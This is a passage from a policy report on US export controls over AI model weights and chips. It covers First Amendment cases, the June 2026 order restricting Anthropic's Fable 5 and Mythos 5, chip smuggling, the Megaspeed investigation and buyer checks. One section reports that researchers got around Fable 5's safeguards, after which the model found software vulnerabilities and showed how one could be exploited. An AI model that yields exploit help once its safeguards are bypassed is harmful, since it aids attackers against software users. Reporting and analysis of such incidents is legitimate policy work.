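The Treasury Department runs a separate system of economic sanctions, which can forbid almost any dealings with a person, company or country. Congress has exempted "information or informational materials" from most of these programs, and weights that anyone can download probably qualify. The exemption doesn't cover paid services for a sanctioned laboratory, so a developer that gives away a model but charges for help with it has to check who its customers are.

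A few specialized models may fall under other laws. The exclusion in the EAR covers only unclassified material. The State Department also has its own rules on military technical data, and publishing such data without government approval may violate them. Those rules would cover a model trained on the design of a guided missile.

The conditions on H200 sales to China limit who may receive weights trained on rented chips. They would probably also prevent the buyer from publishing those weights.

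BIS can also require a license by sending a company an is-informed letter. It sent Anthropic one in June 2026 covering two closed-weight models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### Whether a letter could stop a publication

Suppose a developer announces that it will post a powerful new model on Friday, and on Wednesday BIS sends a letter requiring a license. They would first dispute whether the EAR covers the weights. BIS could argue that it does, and that the letter takes effect, because the weights are still unpublished on Wednesday. The developer could reply that the exclusion applies to anything the posting itself makes public, as the government once explained in its own answers. The developer seems to have the better argument, because otherwise every first publication of technology on the control list would need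 a license, and the exclusion would protect only people who repeat what others have published.

BIS could avoid this problem by adding model weights to the regulation's exceptions, which already cover encryption software and firearm files. The Export Control Reform Act lets it do so without first asking for public comments. The developer would then have to rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

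The closest cases are two from the 1990s about encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export license. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one in May 1999. It held that source code can be speech because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. It also held that the license requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Courts rarely allow prior restraints, and this one gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and barred applicants from challenging a refusal in court.

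The court withdrew the *Bernstein* decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. The decision is therefore not binding precedent, although its argument is well known.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said courts should also consider what the code does. The government may regulate what code does if it has an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than it needs to. The court sent the case back because the export rules had changed, so it never decided whether the old ones were constitutional.

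Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. A programmer can learn how Bernstein's method works by reading his program, but nobody can read 405 billion numbers that way, and no person chose them one by one. Still, researchers study weights to find out how models work, and they need to exchange them to check each other's results. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) concludes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. Going by *Bernstein*, these would include a short deadline for decisions, clear standards and prompt court review of refusals, none of which is provided by a letter to one company with no published criteria.

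If a court treated the weights as speech, the outcome would depend heavily on what people could already download. The government would struggle to show that it needs to suppress a model no better than a free one from China. In a similar case in 1979, a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published much the same information. The government would have a much stronger case against a model far ahead of any public one if there were good evidence that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

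Even an unlawful letter could stop publication for a while. Few companies would publish the weights and then contest the letter, because a willful violation of the export laws is a crime and nobody can take back published weights. A small research group might have more to gain from a lawsuit than a large company that depends on BIS for other licenses.

### Published weights in Canadian, EU and Chinese law

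Canada and the European Union don't include the weights of general-purpose AI models on their export control lists, so publishing them needs no export permit in either place. Both also exempt technology and software "in the public domain", using wording from the Wassenaar Arrangement that closely matches that of the US exemption. To qualify, the material must be available without restrictions on further dissemination, but copyright alone does not count as a restriction.

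The European exemption may be narrower in practice. EU law defines an export to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union, so an upload can be an export. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export license before he sent the journal *Science* a paper on how bird flu could spread through the air between mammals. He applied under protest and received the license. A court in Haarlem upheld the requirement the next year, in part because the findings were not yet in the public domain. An appeals court later set that ruling aside without deciding whether he had needed a license.

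Fouchier's paper would have needed no license under the older American answers. If the EU ever listed model weights, a developer in Amsterdam might therefore need permission for a first release that an American developer could make freely. The public-domain exemptions in Canada and the EU are also notes to their control lists, so it is less certain how far they limit the separate rules that both have on weapons-related uses of unlisted items.

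China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. AsiaOne reported that month, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. This suggests that a Chinese company could share an already public model without a license but might need a simplified license to release a new one. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

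If the final rules keep this approach, the Chinese government could stop or delay the release of a Chinese open-weight model, a power the US government has not given itself over American models. The ministry has promised that most AI technology will stay freely exportable, so it may rarely use this power.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

Both the Biden and Trump administrations decided against restricting open weights, for somewhat different reasons. President Biden ordered a report on the subject, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published in July 2024. The report compared the risks of open models with those that closed models, search engines and textbooks already create, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, test models and prepare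 to act if the risks grew.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more enthusiastic about open models. It described them as valuable to start-ups, researchers and companies that cannot send sensitive data to an outside provider, and it aimed to make American open models the standard around the world. It left the decision to release a model to the developer. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls.

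A 2024 bill in Congress, the ENFORCE Act, would have given BIS explicit power to control exports of AI systems, but it did not become law. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to ban AI imports from China and AI exports to China. Critics feared that the bill could make it a crime to download a Chinese model or to post an American one where people in China could get it.

More recent proposals are less sweeping. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones moved forward in September 2026. Meanwhile, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The power to block models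 would matter most for open weights, because the government would have to use it before release, whereas it can order a company to switch off a hosted model weeks afterward.

Industry groups have lobbied against limits. By August 3, more than 270 organizations had signed a letter opposing premature restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers in December to preserve access to open models, partly because they lower the cost of AI. Some of these companies have a direct interest. Microsoft, which hosts the July letter, rents out the computers on which customers run open models. Even so, a free model that a company can run anywhere does limit what other AI providers can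 charge, which supports the argument about cost.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). It argues that developers who want a model they can modify increasingly start with a Chinese one.

Some people in Washington want to restrict Chinese models instead. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over claims that it had copied American models. Zhou instead expects bans on government purchases, technical defenses against copying and support for American competitors. Listing a Chinese lab would reduce its access to American goods, but Americans could still download its models, because the list restricts what people send to a company. A ban on use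 would need a different law, and Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether the government could implement such a ban.

### Whether free weights undercut the chip controls

The United States restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips but lets anyone give them models trained on those chips. Meta used about 31 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. A Chinese company renting 757 H100s, the most the remote access rule allows without a license, would need more than four and a half years to do the same amount of computing. It could instead download the trained model, a file of about 810 gigabytes, in an afternoon.

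In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted one of Meta's older Llama models for military intelligence. Meta's license forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban in China. The episode is evidence that license terms don't work, but weaker evidence that China gained much, because the model was small and already outdated.

The most common reply is that Chinese labs now publish strong open models of their own. An American release helps a Chinese lab only to the extent that it is better than what the lab can already download. In 2023, Meta's models were the best available, so Chinese labs did benefit from their release. In late 2026, the leading American labs keep their strongest models closed, and others build on Chinese open models instead. Requiring a license for an American model weaker than China's GLM-5 would therefore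 not deny China anything.

Weights also don't replace chips for most purposes. A company that downloads a model still needs chips to serve it to users, and many more to run experiments and train a successor. The model can save some computing power by writing code or generating training data for that work, but chip controls still limit how much the company can do with it.

Supporters of open release add that if American developers stop publishing their models, users in Brazil or Indonesia will build on Chinese ones. This is a good reason to want competitive American open models, but a weaker answer to concerns about military use, because an army can download an American model as easily as a Brazilian start-up can.

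The case for a restriction is therefore much stronger for a model well ahead of every public one than for open weights in general. BIS drew a similar distinction in 2025 when it exempted closed models that were no better than the best open one. A control on publication could use the same comparison and require a license only for a model clearly better than any already available to download. This rule would affect few developers and would be easier to defend in court than a general ban.

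Such a control would depend on testing before release because, if the government waits for evidence, as the NTIA recommended, the first clear sign of danger may come from a model that is already public. The government could then restrict the next model but not that one. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, so export controls can work only at particular chokepoints. These include chips and the time between the end of training and the upload.

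## The 2026 order restricting access to Anthropic's models

The first export control the US government enforced on an AI model covered two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 12 to June 30, 2026. The Commerce Department imposed it with an is-informed letter, so it needed neither a compute threshold nor an entry on the control list.

### From the first letter to the return of access

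Anthropic had released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They are built on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and was meant for everyone. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners, who could use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

On the evening of Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The letter covered exports, reexports, in-country transfers and deemed exports, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff.

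Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

A second letter, on June 26, lifted the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

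The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. A set of US organizations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic and the government kept discussing access for other partners. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did and promised in return:

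- It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported bypass more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests.
- It will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
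- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.

Lutnick's second letter mentions a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" but gives no details, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this the government demanded.

### The security dispute

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and showed how an attacker could exploit one of them.

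David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

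Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later tested this and reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

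If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker who had read the Amazon report, since Kimi K2.7 could do the same work. But the tests covered only what Amazon had found. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, so officials could reasonably worry that someone would find a wider bypass after the narrow one. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a wider bypass in thousands of hours of testing, and that if a narrow one were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release any models.

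### The two legal grounds

Commerce regularly sends is-informed letters to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers and often follows them with a public rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreigner. It cited section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act and section 744.22(b) of the EAR.

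Section 4817 covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It fits better than the other provision because it has no list of countries, and it lets Commerce impose an interim control by telling a person that an export needs a license. An export control expert cited by Reuters said the department had never used this power before.

Section 4817 applies only to technologies the government has already identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. That process must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether a control would work. BIS asked for comments on AI in 2018, but it listed AI as one of many broad fields and did not identify a particular model. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it (Office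 of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities. Commerce could argue that interim controls exist for dangers that cannot wait for public comments, but that better explains why it acted quickly than how the models became an identified technology.

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The item does not need its own entry on the control list. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

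The letter would have been easier to defend if it had covered only the listed countries and customers whose identity Anthropic had not verified. The best argument for the broader requirement is that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a front company in Toronto, and Anthropic had no quick way to rule this out. This supports looking beyond the listed countries, but the same argument would justify a license for every laptop sold abroad, and "specific exports" would then mean very little. The letter also left Americans free to use the models, although a spy can steal an American's password as easily as a Canadian's. When Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees regain access two weeks later, he in effect conceded that their nationality was not a sufficient reason to deny it.

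### Whether using a model is an export

Even a well-founded security concern does not help Commerce's legal case if no export takes place. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control, and the legal case differs for each.

| What is controlled | Who needs a license | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone sending the file abroad or giving it to foreign staff | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
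| Dangerous answers | Anthropic, when the model gives a foreigner controlled information | The letter names the models, and no particular answers |
| Any use of the model | Anthropic, for every foreign user | BIS has long treated access to hosted software as a service |

Commerce's claim is strongest for the weights, because copying them to a server in Ireland, for example, would send a file out of the country. The department must still show that the weights are "technology", meaning information required for a particular item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter does not specify one. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but it already did in 1996, long before anyone had a model like Fable 5 in mind. If the weights count as software instead, sending them abroad is still an export, but giving them to a foreign engineer in California may not be, because the deemed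 export rule does not cover machine-readable programs.

Dangerous answers could also count as technology. If Fable 5 wrote instructions needed to develop a controlled hacking tool, sending them to a user in Moscow might be an export. This would support requiring a license for certain answers. It would support banning all answers, including recipes and tax advice, only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the fact in dispute.

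The claim of authority over ordinary use is the weakest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. BIS wrote in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough. It took a similar view in its advisory opinions on cloud computing. The House evidently thought BIS needed new authority over remote access when it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January.

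Commerce would probably answer that a foreign lab could use the model's answers for distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also work out source code from a machine-readable program, yet the EAR does not treat giving someone such a program as a deemed export. The comparison works for foreigners in the United States, but less well for those abroad, because sending them the program is an ordinary export. A better reply is that distillation takes a very large number of questions. The risk could justify limits on heavy users, but it hardly makes one question from a law firm in Toronto an export.

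Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. That seems doubtful, since selling access to a model does not make its weights public.

The Treasury could not easily have used its sanctions powers instead. Those powers already apply to some cloud services for Russia, but the exemption for informational materials might cover AI answers. Under the existing export rules, Commerce had a fairly good claim to authority over the weights, but its claim was weak for nearly everything its letter prohibited.

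### Objections from supporters and opponents of regulation

Opponents of AI regulation saw the order as a use of the kind of government power they had warned about. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether Washington now has a kill switch for American AI labs whenever someone reports a vulnerability. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions because the people who defend networks had also lost access to the models.

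Many supporters of regulation also disliked the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it an AI licensing regime, though "not the one anyone asked for". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that month that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after a third-party assessment, with protection against political favoritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure for such decisions. He thinks the order is at least legally plausible, unlike the Pentagon's attempt earlier in 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

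That earlier dispute made some people suspect that the government was punishing Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public satisfaction at the order added to the suspicion. But officials were evidently worried about more than one company's models, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a short list of partners approved by the government, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI limited that release because officials asked it to, which suggests that the threat of a letter may now influence companies more than the letters themselves do.

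Foreign customers learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, wrote that the order angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, lists night vision equipment, satellites and encryption among the products for which strict US controls led buyers to look elsewhere. But he also expects widely exported technology to reach China and Russia one way or another, and he doubts that any technical fix is permanent.

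### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company sued in federal court in Washington, DC, on June 23, asking a judge to cancel the order and signalling that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement.

Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that the model and its answers were informational materials, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company's situation showed how far the order went. Even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality, Legion's Canadian staff would have needed a US license to use their own employer's product.

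Legion's case would have been hard to win on ordinary grounds because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual court review of agency decisions. A judge could not have canceled the order just because it was poorly reasoned. Legion needed to show that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, and it had a serious argument about whether access is an export.

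No judge decided that question. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A later challenge may end the same way, because an order that lasts less than three weeks can end before a court rules on it. Anthropic had the most to lose, but it did not need to sue once it had negotiated an end to the restrictions.

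### What the order means for downloadable weights

The AI Diffusion Rule used a compute threshold, a counting method and several exemptions to define which weights it covered, while Lutnick's letter named two products. The government can therefore still restrict a particular model, even though the control list entry for model weights was removed in November. It can send a developer a letter even if the model was trained with well under 10²⁶ operations.

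A letter to a developer gives the government much less control over a model once people can download it. If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights on June 9, by June 12 it could not have switched off the copies or added the new classifier to them, and the weights would probably have been outside the EAR under the published-information exclusion. Kimi K2.7 remained available throughout the dispute, and no letter to an American company could have changed that.

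The government thus has more practical control over access to a model but clearer legal authority over the export of its weights. It could stop people from using Fable 5 almost at once, but had a weak claim that their use was an export. Sending weights abroad is much more clearly an export, but a license requirement is useful only until the developer publishes them. The early access Anthropic promised could help officials identify a dangerous model in time, but Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, and its promise does not bind developers that do.

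### The claimed power since June

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the remote access rule as a control on chips, so the rule neither confirms nor limits the power that Commerce claimed over models. If BIS had been confident that remote use is itself an export, it could have regulated rentals more directly. Its choice of a chip control is modest evidence that the old view, that using a cloud service is not an export, still holds. But the agency may have just preferred an approach that was easier to defend in court.

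Congress could strengthen the government's position by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The Senate proposal to let the government block unsafe models would address the problem more directly, because it would not depend on treating a chatbot's answer as an export. BIS could also act alone. Mayer Brown suggests that it might publish technical criteria under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that are not yet on the control list. Developers would then know which models the government worries about before they release them. Until one of these things happens, the government can cite the June letters as a precedent, although no court has approved them.

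## How restricted chips reach China and how sellers check buyers

Smugglers bring restricted chips into China mainly through companies in other countries that pretend to be the final customer. Chinese companies also rent restricted chips that stay in foreign data centers. News reports often fail to distinguish renting from smuggling, although renting was usually legal until November 2026.

### Smuggling cases

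A smuggler needs a company that can buy from an American seller without raising suspicion. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with using Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that despite its name had never sold real estate, to buy Nvidia chips for China. Prosecutors say the group exported 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025 and received $3.89 million from China. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

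Smugglers also lie about what they are shipping and who will use it. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a Texas company called Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan. The Justice Department announced both cases on December 8, 2025, the same day President Trump announced the H200 sales to China.

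Other servers reach China by resale after what looks like an ordinary purchase. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people over about $2.5 billion worth of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that the group set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to count. More recently, prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight GPUs per server, the shipment would total 7,336 GPUs.

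### Chips that stay abroad

*China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the British cloud company Nscale gave ByteDance access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway. The customer was Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, which brought in 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for a US stock market listing.

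This arrangement required no smuggling or falsified documents. The chips have a combined TPP of at least 72 million, six times the amount a data center may now supply to Chinese companies without a license. An outsider who saw only the name Spring would have had trouble recognizing the arrangement, so identifying a customer's ultimate parent matters as much for rentals as for sales.

A cloud company can also rent out most of its chips lawfully while sending some to China. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of doing this.

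### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its current name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its sole owner is Swiftdata, a Singaporean company formed in October 2023. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue grew from nothing to $294 million. It described itself on its website as an Nvidia Cloud Partner.

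Since 2023 Megaspeed has reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, in hardware worth $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026)). Internal records that Reuters reviewed list $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US controls, including deals with an Alibaba subsidiary (AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars).

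The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that the $13.3 billion combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions from 2024 and 2025, so some business may be counted twice. The total does not measure chips delivered, let alone chips smuggled, and about $300 million of it is cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries.

Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had paid $3.6 billion in refundable deposits and signed agreements for computing capacity through 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*. The deposits suggest that Megaspeed was building largely for one Chinese customer, which would have been lawful at the time if the chips stayed in data centers outside China and Alibaba only rented them. Stanciuc also reports an $804 million order for GB300 systems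 from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The order should have worried anyone checking the supply chain, but it doesn't show where the systems went.

### The investigation of Megaspeed

In a joint statement on November 16, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement identifies as its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

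It is unclear when Alice Huang ran Megaspeed. Media reports said she left as managing director in late 2023, but US officials interviewed her as chief executive a year and a half later. AsiaOne found only two other people listed as officers of Megaspeed and its owner. If Huang was still in charge in 2025, the company's public filings did not show it.

In late November, reports placed a GB300 rack at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte called it a licensed sample that had gone to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How it reached China is unconfirmed. Nvidia's ban on Megaspeed had been in place for several months by then, so if Megaspeed did obtain the rack, the ban failed because another company could still buy one.

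| Question | What is known in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did Megaspeed buy large numbers of Nvidia chips? | Yes, though the total of 136,000 comes from press reports |
| Did it do business with Alibaba? | Internal records reviewed by Reuters show deposits and contracts |
| Did it send chips to China? | US officials suspect so, but announced no charges against it in their November statement |
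| Did Nvidia know of any diversion? | Nobody has shown this, and Nvidia says it complied with the controls |
| Did Alice Huang work for Chinese intelligence? | US officials reportedly suspect so, without having proved it publicly |

Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed since October 2025 over suspected breaches of local law. The home affairs ministry denied a report that Singapore had separately investigated Alice Huang's alleged intelligence links. Megaspeed has announced an audit of its restricted GPUs and says it takes US export law "extremely seriously".

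Commerce's handling of the case is disputed. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) alleges that the department told investigators to clear any contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, after Nvidia's lawyer called him. Commerce has not said who gave the instruction, and the timing doesn't prove that the lawyer asked for it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the department over its restrictions on Megaspeed.

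### The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive and the inquiry in Congress

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, after reports of his affair with Alice Huang and of another with an Nvidia executive. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, reports that the board had promised four days earlier to investigate the relationship with Alice Huang. Nvidia's shares fell 10 percent before the market opened, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

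The board rejected Huang's offer to return, then reinstated him on November 23 after President Trump had publicly asked it to. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump also cited the attorney general's assurance that the government knew of nothing illegal Huang had done, and urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The assurance did not cover Megaspeed, which was still under criminal investigation.

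House committees questioned Huang under oath for more than 11 hours on December 1. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made or why it stopped selling. He said that he had thought Megaspeed had "good operations" and that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance. The committee's Republican majority selected and wrote the takeaways. The full transcript came out three days later with the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

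At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgment that smugglers had taken advanced Nvidia chips to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

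Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. The committee has also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

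The testimony of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shows that he now accepts that smuggling happens. He could not describe how Nvidia had vetted Megaspeed, one of its biggest customers in the region. The testimony does not show that Nvidia knew where Megaspeed's chips were going. Nvidia's customer files and its correspondence with server makers would be better evidence of what the company knew than Huang's memory.

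### The checks a seller should make

In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on preventing the diversion of advanced chips. A seller can put the main checks in this order, starting with the ones that cost least:

1. **Ownership.** The seller traces the buyer to its ultimate parent and finds out where that parent has its headquarters. If the buyer will not say, the seller cannot apply the headquarters test and should not ship.
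2. **Date of incorporation.** A customer formed since the controls began in October 2022 may exist to get around them. The seller asks what the company and its managers did before, and whether they have ever run a data center.
3. **Capacity of the site.** The seller compares the power and cooling at the site with what the order needs. A lease, a letter from the electricity company or an engineer's visit can settle this.
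4. **Address.** The servers should go to the data center where they will run. An apartment, a shared office or a freight forwarder's warehouse is a warning sign when the buyer gives it as the final destination.
5. **Verification after installation.** The seller confirms that the same servers are running at the site, and checks again later.

Data center operators have to check their tenants' ownership in the same way. A seller that finds a warning sign has to resolve it before shipping. Shipping anyway can count as knowledge of a violation.

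Megaspeed shows why sellers shouldn't apply the list mechanically. The company dates from 2015, so it would pass a check of its incorporation date alone. A seller would have had to notice its new name in March 2023, its new owner that October and the jump in its assets the following year. None of these changes proves smuggling, but together they called for a visit to its data centers before selling it billions of dollars' worth of servers.

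Each seller also sees only part of the supply chain. Nvidia often sells to a server maker, which sells to a distributor, which sells to the cloud company. Each seller can truthfully say that its own customer looked legitimate, so the company that ships the finished servers has to ask about the final user even if it never deals with that user.

### An invented order

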